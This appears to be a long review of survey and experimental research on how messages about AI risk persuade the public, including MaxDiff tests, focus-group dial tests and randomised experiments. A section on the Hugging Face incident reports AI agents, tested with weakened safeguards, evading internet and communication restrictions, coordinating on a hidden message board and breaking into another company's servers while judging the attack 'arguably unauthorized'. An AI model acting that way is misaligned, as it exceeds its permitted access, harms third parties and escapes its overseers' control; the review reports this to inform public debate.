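Campaigners want to know whether comparing superintelligence to a nuclear weapon persuades people. A proper experiment takes time and money, so they often use quicker methods, such as showing people several messages and asking which is best, or playing a speech to a small group and recording the reaction to each line. These methods are good at identifying the messages an audience likes, but those may not be the ones that change people's minds.

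### Eighteen messages from the Seismic Foundation

The Seismic Foundation wants to get the public to demand rules for AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that the foundation and its partners ran on 20 and 21 October 2025. They asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. One of the mental health messages read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore."

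The researchers used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each of the 1,063 people answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. This gave 63,780 showings in all, or about 3,540 for each message. People find this easier than ranking 18 messages at once. It also stops them from calling everything very important, as they can when they rate messages one at a time.

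The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide by the number of times it was shown. If people saw a message about jobs 3,540 times, and chose it as best 1,240 times and as worst 530 times, it would score 710 divided by 3,540, or 0.20. A message with the best and worst counts reversed would score −0.20. If everyone chose at random, each message would be chosen as best about as often as worst, a quarter of the time each, and would score about zero.

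In the Seismic test, messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, so that theme seems to work however it is phrased. Messages about weapons did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst than as best, and existential risk ranked last.

Chance is unlikely to explain that. With 3,540 showings, the margin of error on a single message's score is only about 0.02 to 0.04, depending on how consistently each person chose. A bigger worry is that only three sentences represent each theme. The line about the therapist pulled down the average for mental health, while the other two messages on that theme averaged zero. If the therapist line had scored −0.30, the theme's average would have been −0.10. One badly chosen sentence could also have lowered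 the average for existential risk.

The messages were also all about the same length, which is fair in one sense but favours themes that need no explanation, such as losing a job. Most listeners need several steps of argument to see how people could lose control of a machine, and ControlAI's briefings for British parliamentarians took 45 minutes.

Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in their detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which the researchers attribute to a concern with security. This is the study's most useful finding for anyone trying to reach conservatives, but it doesn't show that these voters fear losing control of AI. Someone who worries that terrorists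 will use AI to build a weapon may assume that the AI will obey them.

### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people become defensive when reminded of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected with their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that these ideas come from other fields and that they have no direct experimental evidence that the ideas apply to AI.

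The explanation about death doesn't fit the results very well. Weapons of mass destruction also kill many people, yet messages about them did better. The researchers cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in changing public opinion. They attribute this to viewers having seen pictures of Hiroshima and to many people then alive remembering bombed cities. That is plausible, but it means that familiarity made the difference, and people will listen to a message about mass death if they can picture it.

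Jobs was the winning theme in a test that asked which message would make people take political action. This is odd, because people in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. Perhaps respondents answered the easier question of which problem mattered most to them. If so, the scores measure concern more than willingness to act.

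The researchers also cite Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots spread in August 2025. This is weak evidence about persuasion, since people can change their minds without searching for anything, and the researchers say that search data are volatile. The search data and the message test also predate the incidents and warnings of 2026.

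Trippenbach and colleagues still want governments to reduce catastrophic risks. They propose building public pressure over AI's effects on jobs and children, then directing it towards measures such as testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which could later cover larger dangers. They admit that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. Even a strict testing law might only require companies to check how a chatbot treats a lonely teenager, not whether a system would resist correction. If the plan works, it will produce policies that protect people from catastrophic risks, but many of those people still won't believe the risks are real.

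### Dial tests and the Hugging Face incident

In a dial test, people rate a speech as they listen by turning a dial or moving a slider, often on a scale from 0 to 100. The researcher averages the ratings at each moment to see which lines raised or lowered them. In a small group, one or two strong reactions can move the average a long way. Each rating also depends on what came before, because a listener who already likes the speaker will probably rate the next line higher.

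Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, ran two rounds of tests in 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which failed to convince conservatives. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced those warnings with the story of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

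Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An autonomous AI system had broken into its servers and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public, and didn't yet know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI announced five days later that the attack had come from its own models.

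OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was testing how well several models could hack software, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models ran as many separate agents, without permission to use the internet or, in most cases, to communicate with each other. They got around both restrictions, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but still served its goal. Outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt broadly agree with this account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which also describes agents that coordinated a hack over several days.

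The incident is good evidence for one step in the argument about loss of control, because capable systems evaded restrictions that stood between them and a goal, although nobody had told them to. It is much weaker evidence for the later steps. The agents were trying to pass a test, their safeguards were weaker than those on OpenAI's public products, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs once it noticed. A listener could fairly conclude that AI companies have less control over their models than they thought, and still consider extinction very unlikely.

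According to Engagious, the story had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them. This fits the objection of the conservative reader who told AE Studio that nobody had shown AI to have any ability to destroy humanity. An actual attack at least partly answers that objection, unlike a list of worried executives.

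The story also asks for less trust in AI companies. A conservative who thinks that Altman exaggerates the dangers in order to advertise his products can still believe OpenAI when it admits that those products attacked another company. (A real cynic might regard even that as advertising.)

Still, Engagious changed more than one thing between the rounds. It replaced the claim that AI is making people "dumber" with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing", which scored much better. In the new script, it also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Participants then brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Star Trek*, and Engagious suggests that the films gave them a familiar reference point. But the script's mention of Hollywood probably prompted them to bring up films, and the test can't show whether the films helped.

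The news had also changed. OpenAI first described the agents' secret message board publicly on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This probably made little difference, since most participants hadn't heard of the incident at all.

The groups were probably small, as focus groups usually are, but Engagious gives neither their sizes nor the dial scores. If each round had 20 conservatives, and 7 found the catastrophic risks plausible in July and 12 in August, the share would have risen from 35% to 60%, but chance alone could easily produce that change. Engagious also doesn't name a client in the memo, whose main finding is that there is a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". A campaign deciding how to spend its money would want to know who paid for that finding and how large the effect was.

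### From present problems to specific rules

Engagious recommends a speech in four parts:

1. Begin with problems that people already recognise: lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. Tell the story of the Hugging Face attack.
3. Move on to future dangers. People could use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI could itself become a threat.
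4. Propose particular rules.

The proposed rules would have the Department of Energy test AI systems, make companies report worrying incidents, and require a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. They would also tighten export controls on AI chips, let states pass their own safety laws if Congress does nothing, and give citizens more say over data centres.

Before the research, Engagious expected that starting with present problems would earn a speaker the credibility to discuss catastrophe. The results are consistent with that, but the memo reports no test of the same material in another order, so a speaker who opened with Hugging Face might do just as well.

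Conservatives in the second round were "grudgingly willing" to accept regulation after hearing the speech. In both rounds they were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals thought companies would flout the rules or the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators.

A conservative who dislikes regulators can still see the value of a kill switch, so a campaigner may be more persuasive describing the switch than arguing about the size of government. But a rule's popularity in a focus group is little evidence that it would work. A kill switch is useful against a system that can't copy itself or stop people from using the switch, but arguments for existential risk concern systems that might do both.

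Participants in the first round supported the six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So if the Hugging Face story worked as Engagious believes, it mainly made the danger more believable. Campaigners may not need the story if they only want votes for mandatory testing, but it could matter more for getting voters to accept real costs, because people who see no danger have little reason to keep supporting a rule once it becomes expensive.

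Conservatives were also more concerned than liberals that China or another country would obtain chips and use them against America. Some conservative men feared that if America regulated itself, nothing would restrain China. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. This was probably only a handful of people, but the result is encouraging for advocates of a treaty. It suggests that some conservatives who raise the China objection want China restrained too and do not want to race.

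### A pope, a senator and an investor

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) used a larger survey to compare five statements by real public figures. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal attempts to override state AI laws. The sample concentrated on Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah, with a separate national sample. Respondents read the statements in random order, without the speakers' names.

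| Speaker | Gist of the statement | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and empowers a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Faster scientific progress through AI will hugely improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | America should cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
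| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

Andreessen's statement split voters almost evenly, with 31% disagreeing. Only 21% disagreed with Sacks's and 18% with Altman's, so voters were not hostile to every argument for AI. They liked the promise of scientific progress much better than the idea of a duty to build AI.

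Because the statements were anonymous, the result is not evidence of the Pope's influence. A Catholic might give his words more weight if they knew he wrote them, and someone who dislikes Hawley might turn against a statement they had agreed with once they learned it was his. The statements also differ in strength. The Pope asks developers to show "a genuine reverence for life", which is hard to oppose, while Andreessen makes one of the largest claims anyone could make for a technology. A fairer test of caution against enthusiasm would compare statements of similar strength.

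None of the five statements mentions extinction. Someone who agrees with Hawley may think AI will enrich a few billionaires while remaining completely under their control. Supporters of a message that had similar success in Britain may think the same. For *UK Compass*, the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights tested several ways of presenting AI regulation to British voters. Only one, which described regulation as reining in the power of technology billionaires, appealed to both Greens and supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK. That message could bring together the same sort of coalition as Bannon and Sanders did in Washington.

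Toscano and Stone also told each respondent that a Republican or Democratic candidate held one of three positions, choosing the party and position at random, and asked whether this made the respondent more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Candidates of both parties gained support among their own voters by backing liability for AI companies for harm to children. In the states where Trump did best, Republican candidates lost support if they wanted to stop states from regulating AI. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than agreement with a quotation, but people are poor judges of what would change their vote, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

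The Institute for Family Studies' public summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, calls rapid AI development "a political loser for Republicans". Toscano and Stone write that no pro-AI position is a winner for politicians. Their figures are more mixed. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who would limit state regulation, and Republicans in the most Democratic states favoured Republican candidates who would.

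### What opponents of regulation tell voters

Engagious also tested an opposing script. Participants did not believe its claims that AI would transform health, food production and the economy, or that it would solve its own demand for energy. They also didn't see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But a test of pro-safety messages may not include the best case against them, and the industry's political allies often make different arguments.

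The largest of these allies is Leading the Future, a network of political committees. Its main funders are Andreessen's venture capital firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. According to WYSU (2026), its stated aims include opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Before the Texas primary in March, one of its affiliates ran an advertisement praising the Republican candidate Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement never explicitly mentioned AI and referred only to his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China".

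The AI-funded group presumably left AI out of its advertisement because it doubted that the subject would attract Republican primary voters. Elsewhere it has been more open. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) describes its efforts to sell voters on the economic benefits of AI, and reports that it has had more success in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones. That doesn't prove the advertisements work, because a committee can improve its record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

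Campaigners trying to persuade conservatives would find an opposing script about beating China harder to counter than the one Engagious used. Conservatives in the focus groups were already worried about China, and could agree with the script without believing in miracle cures.

### Losing a comparison and changing a mind

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from their test that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", but MaxDiff can't establish that because it only compares messages with each other. Every question produces one best message and one worst, so if people see all the messages equally often, the 18 scores must add up to zero. Some messages will therefore have negative scores even if all 18 would persuade people to sign a petition, and the winner will have a positive score even if none would.

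People also tend to prefer messages they already agree with, and those messages have few minds left to change. Suppose 80 people in 100 believe AI threatens jobs and 20 believe it threatens human survival. A message about jobs raises the first number to 82, and a message about extinction raises the second to 30. The extinction message has changed five times as many minds, but most of the 100 would still choose the jobs message if asked to compare the two.

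An average score can also hide a committed minority. If people choose one message as best in 10% of its showings and as worst in 40%, it scores −0.30, while a message that is everyone's second choice scores zero. The first message might still collect more petition signatures, because people seldom sign a petition for their second choice. This matters more to a campaign that needs a few thousand volunteers than to a candidate who needs a majority.

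Dangers involving loss of control can rate much higher when people judge each danger separately. When Toscano and Stone asked voters when AI companies should face major penalties, 70% supported them if a chatbot convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. The second case is far short of extinction, but it involves a machine acting against human wishes. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), majorities accepted the benefits of advanced AI as good reasons to develop it and the risks as good reasons not to, which a forced choice between the two would not have shown.

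In dial tests for *UK Compass*, messages that offered hope without saying who would deliver it scored well as people listened, but their ratings "collapsed on reflection" and opinion of them split along party lines. The messages that held up best named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a remedy. The Hugging Face story has all three if the speaker follows it with a specific rule, but Engagious does not report asking its participants again a week later.

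A better test would show each person only one message and then compare the groups. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes part of such a design, in which researchers measured how well 250 people understood AI, then randomly gave each of them one of five definitions. To test the Hugging Face story, a researcher could give some conservatives a script that includes it and others the same script with the executives' warnings in its place. Both groups would then answer questions about the risk and particular policies. With about 400 people in each group, the researcher would have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference.

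## Randomised experiments on arguments for AI risk

Asking people the same question before and after they read an argument tests persuasion more directly than asking which message they prefer. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls that did this with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and made the estimate again.

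In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Estimates were already fairly high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

A sign test gives a rough idea of how easily chance could produce this result. It leaves out the people who didn't move and treats each of the others as a coin toss, equally likely to go up or down. Out of 500 people, about 100 went up and 75 went down. Tossing 175 coins gives a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. AI Impacts rounded its percentages, so the true figure could be from about 3% to 13%. The poll is therefore only weak evidence that the arguments made people more worried on balance.

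### What happened when people saw the other side

In its first poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. If the 28 who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. So this poll, though much smaller than the main one, is better evidence that something lowered people's estimates than the main poll is that anything raised them. Some participants lowered their estimate even though they said they found the argument fairly compelling.

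AI Impacts blames the counterarguments, because estimates rose overall in later polls that left them out. That is probably right, but the comparison is between different polls, not randomly chosen groups in the same poll. Something else may also have changed, since 70% of people in the first poll gave a different answer the second time, compared with 35% in the main one. A proper test would show the counterarguments to a random half of a single poll's respondents.

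One reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument. This might just raise people's scores again, because the last message they read sways them most. The reader hoped that it would instead cancel the effect of merely seeing an objection, leaving only the effect of the argument. Either result would be useful, because sceptics hear objections from politicians, companies and scientists all the time, and these could easily erase the 1.3 points that a message gains when nobody answers it.

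### The sham argument and the experts

AI Impacts made one of the eleven arguments a sham to see how much people's answers change for no good reason. It was introduced like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the text only argued that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked third from last at raising estimates, ahead of two of the real arguments.

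The rating makes some sense, since the text may be quite a good argument that AI will produce a lot of music. But the rating also shows that people can find a message compelling without becoming more worried about extinction, which is a problem for message rankings like the one by Trippenbach and colleagues.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes going out of control. One was that people given vast power by AI would pursue futures that others would find catastrophic. The rest were about destructive new tools and the speed of events. Arguments about AI systems as a new kind of agent with bad goals ranked next. These rankings are rough, because only about 45 people saw each argument and perhaps 16 of them changed their answer.

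The argument from expert opinion, which advocates often use, did worst, probably because it included a number. Participants read that experts put substantial credence on human extinction, "e.g. 5%". The median participant had started at 11%, so many learned that the experts were less worried than they were, and those who trusted the experts had reason to lower their estimates.

This result therefore doesn't show that people ignore experts. It also doesn't count against the ControlAI staff's practice of handing British parliamentarians the 2023 statement, because the statement contains no probability. An expert estimate of 5% would alarm someone whose own estimate is 0.1%, so a campaigner could use the figure with such people and leave it out when talking to the general public.

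The form of the question also affected the answers. AI Impacts gave some people a text box, some a slider and some a set of buttons showing ranges. People with a slider changed their estimates more, both up and down, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People with buttons gave much lower estimates to begin with, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal.

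The buttons could also have exaggerated small changes, as the ranges in the survey by Kestin and Soares could. AI Impacts scored each range at roughly its geometric mean (the square root of the product of its endpoints), so the 1–5% button counted as about 2.2% and the 5–25% button as about 11.2%. If 15 people in 100 went from 4% to 6% and nobody else changed their mind, the measured average would rise by about 1.3 percentage points, while the true average would rise by 0.3.

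### Bigger effects without a control group

A 2023 study by Alexia Georgiadis found much larger effects. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*, she showed 500 American and Dutch adults a news article or video about the danger of AI, such as a Vox article, a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears or a video of Elon Musk's warnings. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did.

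Everyone in the study saw a warning, so there was no control group to show how much of the rise came from people giving the answer they thought the researcher wanted. Comparing videos with articles is more informative, because people in both groups could guess the study's purpose. But the study used only a few of each, and a Musk video differs from a Vox article in many ways besides format.

Georgiadis also asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. More than 90% didn't mention AI at first, according to Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to raise awareness of such dangers. On average, 40% ranked AI higher or mentioned it for the first time after reading or watching an item about AI causing extinction. This shows that people remembered the topic for a few minutes, but not that they believed AI was a more likely cause than nuclear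 war.

The scoring makes the result look better than it is, because Georgiadis counted a rise in someone's estimate as an effect but a fall as no effect. Under that rule, AI Impacts could have reported that its arguments raised awareness in 20% of people without mentioning the 15% who moved in the opposite direction. The average increase of 6.8 points doesn't have this problem, because falls lower the average.

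Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, reports a pilot study in which 100 people spent about three minutes reading one of four short explanations. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concludes that brief explanations can shift public opinion.

However, Wilson asked people only once, after they had read the text, how it had affected them. People can easily say that a text made them "more concerned", and saying that it had no effect seems rude. When AI Impacts asked for an estimate twice, only 20% of people gave a higher one the second time. The studies asked about different things, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that large suggests people are poor judges of how much their views have changed. Wilson also had no control group, and 20 of the 100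 participants were friends and family.

The four texts covered expert views, AI systems that take goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence and a story about gradually losing control. The story scored highest, at 1.88 for increased concern, and the text on literal goals scored lowest, at 1.24. With 25 readers for each text, differences of this size would arise by chance about 18% of the time. The pilot is a reason to test the story properly, but it doesn't show that stories work better.

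### Fear, hope and whether rules would work

Roniger did use a control group. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, she randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups, three of which each read a different article she had written. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe, because people misused it or because it got out of control. One article was purely frightening, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce the danger, and one moved from fear to hope.

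The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of its readers chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were the same size, that is about 21 extra people in 300, too many to attribute to chance. The article also cut the share who chose 1 to a third of the control group's. This is encouraging for anyone trying to persuade sceptics, because people who choose 1 are the firmest sceptics in the sample, though some of them may have moved only to 2.

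Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others. Roniger's analysis suggests that it worked by making people afraid and would have worked better if they had found it more credible.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, modelled on the one that approves medicines. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences among the three were small enough to be due to chance. People who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to support it, and this belief seemed to matter even more than fear of AI. That makes sense, because even someone who is very afraid of AI has no reason to want an agency that wouldn't work.

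But Roniger randomly assigned only the articles, not people's views on whether regulation works. People who already like regulation will tend to say it works, which would produce the same pattern even if hearing about effective rules persuaded nobody. A researcher could settle this by giving everyone the same warning and giving a random half an extra paragraph on how mandatory tests would catch dangerous systems.

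But the frightening article increased support for a six-month pause the most, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to want one. Campaigners for a pause should therefore probably choose a different article from campaigners for a new regulator. The frightening and hopeful articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the risks in the next six months.

On party differences, Roniger notes that Republicans already saw a higher risk but were less supportive of regulation, and she regards the question of how to win their support as unanswered. Her survey dates from around 2023, when YouGov also found conservatives at least as worried as liberals, so her finding about perceived risk is probably out of date. Republicans' lower support for regulation suggests that frightening them further would have been a poor way to win their votes for an agency. Many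 may have needed a reason to think the agency would do its job.

Roniger says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, so some of her results are probably flukes. She also used only one article for each tone, so a difference other than tone could explain why one article did better.

Another experiment, from May 2024, suggests that warnings can change people's opinion of AI more than their opinion of regulation. About 3,000 Americans read either a one-sentence definition of AI or a mock news article of just over 400 words on its benefits or dangers. The negative article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale but raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21. The positive article raised support for development by 0.24 and had no clear effect on support for regulation. Perhaps regulation was already so popular that the negative article could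 not raise support much further.

The negative article concerned matters such as jobs, surveillance and schooling, so the experiment shows little about extinction. Its control group is also flawed, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. This may be why the control group had 1,330 people and the other two had 829 and 877. Some of the measured effect could come from differences between patient readers and people who click through a survey.

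Very short warnings seem to do little. In an earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, some people read a sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity", while others read one promising social progress. Support for developing AI was 55% in the first group, 59% in the second and 58% among people who read neither. Some people also saw pictures of menacing robots from films, which made no difference to their opinions.

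### Longer explanations and named victims

Many sceptics say they have never heard a believable account of how AI could escape control. If so, an explanation should persuade them more than a bare claim. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a Clearer Thinking test that comes close to this comparison. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI. About half saw a short definition of each problem, and the rest also saw a longer description with examples.

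The short definition of superintelligence said only that it might shape civilisation in harmful ways. The longer description explained why a machine told to make as much money as possible would try to stop anyone from switching it off, and said that this could end all life on earth. Across all 16 problems, people who saw the longer descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

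Travis M. concludes that giving people more detail doesn't meaningfully increase their concern, but the figures are too imprecise to show this. Assuming people's average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9, the margin of error was about 0.18, so the true effect could be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.3. An effect of 0.3 would be respectable for a few paragraphs of text.

The effect for superintelligence could also be larger than the average. Most people already know what a scam or a deepfake is, so they learn little from a longer description, but they are less likely to know why a machine might resist being switched off. Superintelligence ranked only 13th of the 16 concerns, so it could have risen a long way. Every participant saw at least a definition, so the experiment can't measure the effect of the definitions themselves.

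Stories about individuals may work better than descriptions. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. She and her colleagues wrote two versions of a story about each of several dangers, such as biased facial recognition and harmful chatbots. One version followed a single victim and the other gave statistics about the scale of the problem. They asked 1,794 people in America, Britain and Australia how concerned they were before and after reading one story.

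Every story increased concern, and those with a single victim increased it more. As in Georgiadis's study, the difference between the two versions is better evidence than the overall increase. People rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, which seemed to explain their greater effect.

No superintelligence has killed anyone yet, so stories about its victims have to be hypothetical. Ward's most compelling story was also hypothetical, about a person harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent. But it concerns people misusing AI and has little bearing on loss of control. One reader of the results warned that concern is a good measure only if people have also understood something true. A vivid story about a disobedient robot might increase concern but leave people less able to judge a bill.

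Field tried longer texts on AI specialists. He randomly gave each specialist one of three warnings or a neutral magazine article. The first warning was by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. The second, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, was mainly about other technologies, and the third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. Before and after reading, the specialists rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

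Participants who read a warning became slightly more concerned, but not by enough to rule out chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing. Some objected to how the warnings drew conclusions from past trends, and one complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field's experiment was too small to show whether, as he suggests, the specialists had settled worldviews that a short text couldn't shift. Only 87 of the 111 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, the experiment could easily miss even a difference of half a point on a five-point scale. Also, if specialists who disliked a warning were more likely to give up, those who stayed would look more persuaded than the original group was.

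He also found that specialists who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. In his sample, 63% had little or no familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all try to stay switched on and gather resources. He infers that better explanations might reduce scepticism. But the correlation was weak, at −0.23, and people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The sample included safety researchers, who were both worried and well informed, and they alone could account for much of the correlation.

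### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The largest experiments tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in America and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI threatening humanity. Other groups read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

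A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi published 69 predictions before collecting their data. With that many, three or four would probably meet this threshold by luck even if the headlines did nothing, so they adjusted their p-values upwards. The table gives the main effects of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines.

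| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
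| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven figures for present harms are positive, whereas they should be negative if extinction headlines distracted people from these harms. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which only just missed significance. The third experiment was larger and found a small rise. Judging by its unadjusted p-value, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. So the extinction headlines probably didn't make people think present harms less serious, and may have made them slightly more suspicious of AI in general.

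The headlines also made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. This is good evidence that a few headlines can have some effect, at least for a few minutes. But participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge that this wording may mix different judgements. For example, a sceptic could accept that AI will one day be capable of wiping out humanity and still be confident that people won't let it happen.

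People in every group thought existential harm was less likely than present harms. They gave similar ratings to how bad each would be if it happened, which is odd because existential harm would mean the end of humanity. A ten-point scale may leave too little room above the ratings for misinformation and job losses, or people may have had trouble taking the question literally.

The experiments can't show whether talk of extinction affects funding or official agendas, because participants rated each danger separately and could worry about all of them at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible, which could be happening even if no voter has become less concerned about them. But Swoboda and colleagues found little sign of this in public debate.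 Their finding and the experiments together are a fairly good answer to someone who refuses to discuss extinction for fear of distracting the public.

### Chatbot conversations and lasting effects

In these experiments, everyone in a group read the same text, although sceptics have different doubts. A chatbot could ask each person what their objection is and answer it.

*Just the Facts* (2026) uses this approach in two experiments that try to explain why talking to an AI system reduces belief in conspiracy theories. In the standard version, the system answers the person's own belief with reasons and evidence. In other versions, the researchers warn people that the AI will try to change their minds, present the exchange as a debate, or replace the conversation with a single tailored message. A control group chats with the AI about something irrelevant, such as whether cats are better than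 dogs. If people change their minds less when one feature is missing, that feature probably matters.

The same design would suit AI risk, and the comparison with a single tailored message would be especially useful, because campaigners could send one by email. But success with conspiracy theories might not carry over to AI risk. A chatbot can point to facts about the moon landings, whereas warnings about superintelligence rest on a forecast that specialists dispute. The chatbot could probably argue the opposite case just as fluently. Sceptics might also distrust a warning about AI from an AI company's product, or find it surprisingly convincing.

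It is unclear how long these effects last. Neither Georgiadis nor Field tested this. Existential Risk Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of measured effects persisted, which would reduce a rise of 6.8 points to 3.4, but this is a guess based on other subjects. Hoes and Gilardi excluded people who had taken part in one of their experiments from the later ones, so the later experiments could not show whether earlier effects had lasted.

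To find out, a researcher would have to question the same people, including a control group, again after a month or more. The control group matters even more than in a single session, since someone who read a warning in early July 2026 and answered again in August might have become more worried because of the attack on Hugging Face.

Such a study would also have to be much larger than most of these. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, it would need about 220 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6.8 points. Detecting half that effect takes roughly four times as many people, about 870 in each group, or more than 1,200 if three in ten don't come back. Detecting an effect of 1.3 points, like the one in AI Impacts' main poll, would take almost 6,000 in each group. Asking everyone for an estimate at the start would reduce these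 numbers, but it would also give people an earlier answer to remember and repeat.

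## Experiments on security framing and on arguments fitted to conservative values

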